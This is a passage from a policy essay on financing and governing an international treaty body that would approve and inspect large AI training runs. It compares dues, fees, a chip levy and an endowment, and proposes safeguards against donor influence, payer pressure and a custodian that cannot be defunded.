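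| Mix | $20 million | 20 years | 10 years |

If the largest payer is late but does eventually pay, the custodian can keep operating under every design as long as its reserve is full. With a reserve as small as the UN's, a custodian that relied on ordinary dues would run short of money within months. The size of the reserve therefore matters more for handling late payments than the source of yearly income.

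A chip levy does worst when the largest payer stops paying permanently, even though it looks independent of governments. Its money comes from a few companies instead of many national treasuries, and most of those companies answer to one government. The levy is a good way to build up capital while that government supports the custodian, but a poor way to pay salaries once that support ends.

If the United States left the treaty, the custodian would lose American funding, and American companies would no longer need its approval. It could afford to keep inspecting other countries for years, but they would have little reason to accept limits that the leading AI power had rejected. Trade restrictions like those that Trager and colleagues propose might bring the United States back, but a better funding design could not.

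### Gifts and joint pressure

Even a custodian with a $10 billion endowment might find it hard to refuse some gifts, such as twenty engineers offered free of charge by a government, or computing time for safety tests from a company. AI engineers are scarce, and companies can pay them far more than most public bodies can. Such gifts could be useful and still give the donor influence, as the IAEA's cost-free experts show. An engineer on loan from a company could learn how the custodian catches violations, or help to assess a competitor's project.

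The designs differ mainly in how badly the custodian would need such a gift. Under ordinary dues, the need would be greatest when members were paying late. Under fees, the custodian would be most tempted when applications were piling up, and the most likely donors would be the applicants. An endowment would remove the need for cash but not for expertise, so the custodian would need rules on gifts under every design.

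Joint pressure from payers to approve projects is the most difficult test for a financing design. Companies that pay fees compete with one another, but all of them want quick approvals. Chipmakers that pay a levy sell more chips when the custodian approves more projects. Under either system, payers might press for leniency without coordinating.

Governments that pay dues have more varied interests. The United States may want its own projects approved and China's refused, while China may want the opposite. The MIRI draft uses this rivalry by requiring inspectors from both countries to agree before a run that needs approval can start. If one country threatened to withhold money, the other's inspector could still block its project.

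That protection disappears if the two countries both want looser limits. Together they would pay the whole budget and appoint the head of the technical body, and they could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this concentration of power by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI countries. They may be right, but countries outside the Council would be relying on American and Chinese restraint.

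With a 10% ceiling on dues, the two governments together would supply 20% of the budget. Under the mixed design, they would supply only 10%. They could no longer threaten the custodian with immediate insolvency, but they might still persuade other members to change the rules or replace the custodian's head, which no funding design prevents.

### Rules to protect the money

The most useful rule would be to fund every core decision with money that carries no conditions. The IAEA pays its inspectors' salaries this way, but a custodian would have to define the core more broadly, to include the engineers who analyse an application, the computers they test it on and the staff who monitor a run after approval. A donor that paid for any of these could influence a decision without paying the person who signed it.

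Voluntary money could still pay for work such as training courses and one-off reports. Curl endorses three rules from Daugirdas on such gifts: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any donor's share of a programme, and an agreed list of acceptable conditions. A custodian could also bar staff on loan from working on cases involving their employer, home country or a competitor. It could buy computing time at market prices from several suppliers.

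A cap on each payer's share should count money from every route. Otherwise a country could pay 10% of the dues while companies based there paid most of the fees and the whole levy. In the funding mix, the cap could not apply to the levy while the endowment was being built, because American companies would pay most of it. This exemption is acceptable only if the companies have no right to get the money back and no say in how the custodian invests or spends it.

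The custodian should also keep its savings in several countries, because a government can freeze money held by banks on its territory. A treaty could forbid this, but a government in a serious dispute might do it anyway. Suppose that, under the mixed design, the custodian divided its $5 billion endowment and $400 million reserve equally among four countries. If the United States stopped paying dues and froze the quarter held there, the custodian would lose $20 million in dues and $50 million in investment income a year. It would still have $300 million in reserve, enough to cover those losses for more than four years.

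The head of the custodian must be able to use the reserve without asking the members first, or a country that has not paid its dues could help block the money meant to replace them. The treaty could allow withdrawals automatically once unpaid dues reached a certain level. It should also let the custodian keep unspent money, so that it can refill the reserve when a member pays overdue dues.

If access to compute depended on payment, the custodian could penalise non-payment faster than by suspending a country's vote. Curl mentions computing resources among the benefits an AI organisation might suspend. A custodian could stop accepting new applications from a country ninety days after its dues were payable. But it should never stop inspecting that country, because a government could then end inspections by refusing to pay.

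Some governments would miss payments because they could not afford them. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN, the European physics laboratory, agreed to suspend the country's membership fees instead of expelling it. A custodian could do the same for a poor member, whose dues would be small anyway.

Companies might also offer to pay their government's debt to get their applications moving again. Ted Turner's $34 million payment to the UN in 2001 is a precedent, but he was not waiting for the UN to approve a project. If a custodian accepted such payments, its largest applicants could gradually replace governments as its main funders. It would be safer to refuse the payments and let the companies press their government to pay.

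Reviewers should not have to think about financing. In the plan for private AI evaluators, one body decides who is qualified and a separate administrator collects and distributes the money. A custodian could similarly have a finance office check whether a country has paid before its application reaches a reviewer, so that reviewers would not know the size or timing of payments.

### Control of a body that nobody can starve

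One objection to these protections is that a custodian with its own capital could block projects worth billions of dollars, and its member governments could not cut off its money if it became corrupt, lazy or far too cautious. They would be trusting a small group of officials with unusual power over an important technology. The Volcker-Ogata panel had similar concerns about the UN.

The objection is strongest against a pure endowment. It is weaker against capped dues or the mix, because members still approve the budget and could reduce it. The treaty could let members cut the total budget but delay each cut until two years after the vote. Members could then shrink a wasteful custodian but could not quickly punish it for refusing one project.

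Withholding dues is also a crude way to correct bad decisions, because a government that does so over one ruling it dislikes weakens the review of every other application. Judging by the UN and UNESCO disputes, a careless custodian would probably not become more careful after losing a fifth of its staff.

Members could control the custodian's conduct more directly through appointments. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General serves four years, may serve a second term, and can be recalled by the Council. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could presumably act alone to remove a Director-General who had refused one of its projects. But either could block a second term, which gives the Director-General a reason to please both. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, and the treaty could limit recall to serious misconduct or incapacity.

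A second check is to separate rule-making from decisions on individual applications. Member governments would vote on the computing limits and approval criteria, and staff would apply them to each application. Rule changes would not affect applications already under review. If governments wanted to help a particular project, they would have to change the rule for everyone's future projects.

An independent panel could hear appeals from refused applicants and from countries that thought an approval was dangerous. If it heard only applicants, it would push the custodian towards leniency. The custodian would have to give written reasons, although it might need to keep some of them secret to protect companies' technology or to avoid explaining how to build something dangerous.

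Outside reviewers could also check decisions that nobody had appealed. For private evaluators, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests examining a random sample of cases, the most important cases and any that had led to credible complaints. Reviewers would accept the work, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. The same plan calls for an independent annual audit of the fund, with published results. For a custodian, these checks would show whether large payers received faster or gentler treatment, which outsiders cannot test at the IAEA.

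Some governments would still want a way to end the custodian's power altogether, so the treaty could give it a mandate of, say, ten years. Members would again have to agree on a default, this time for when the term ends. If the mandate ended unless members renewed it, a few AI powers could abolish the limits by preventing agreement. A mandate that continued unless two-thirds of members voted to end it would make this harder, because those powers would first have to persuade many others.

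The second version protects the custodian better, but the leading AI countries would have to accept limits they could not easily undo. They could still leave the treaty, which may be why they would agree to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that central control over AI computing could help an authoritarian government, and suggest shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. If members tried to guard against this danger by underfunding the custodian, it would keep the same powers but have fewer staff to use them carefully.
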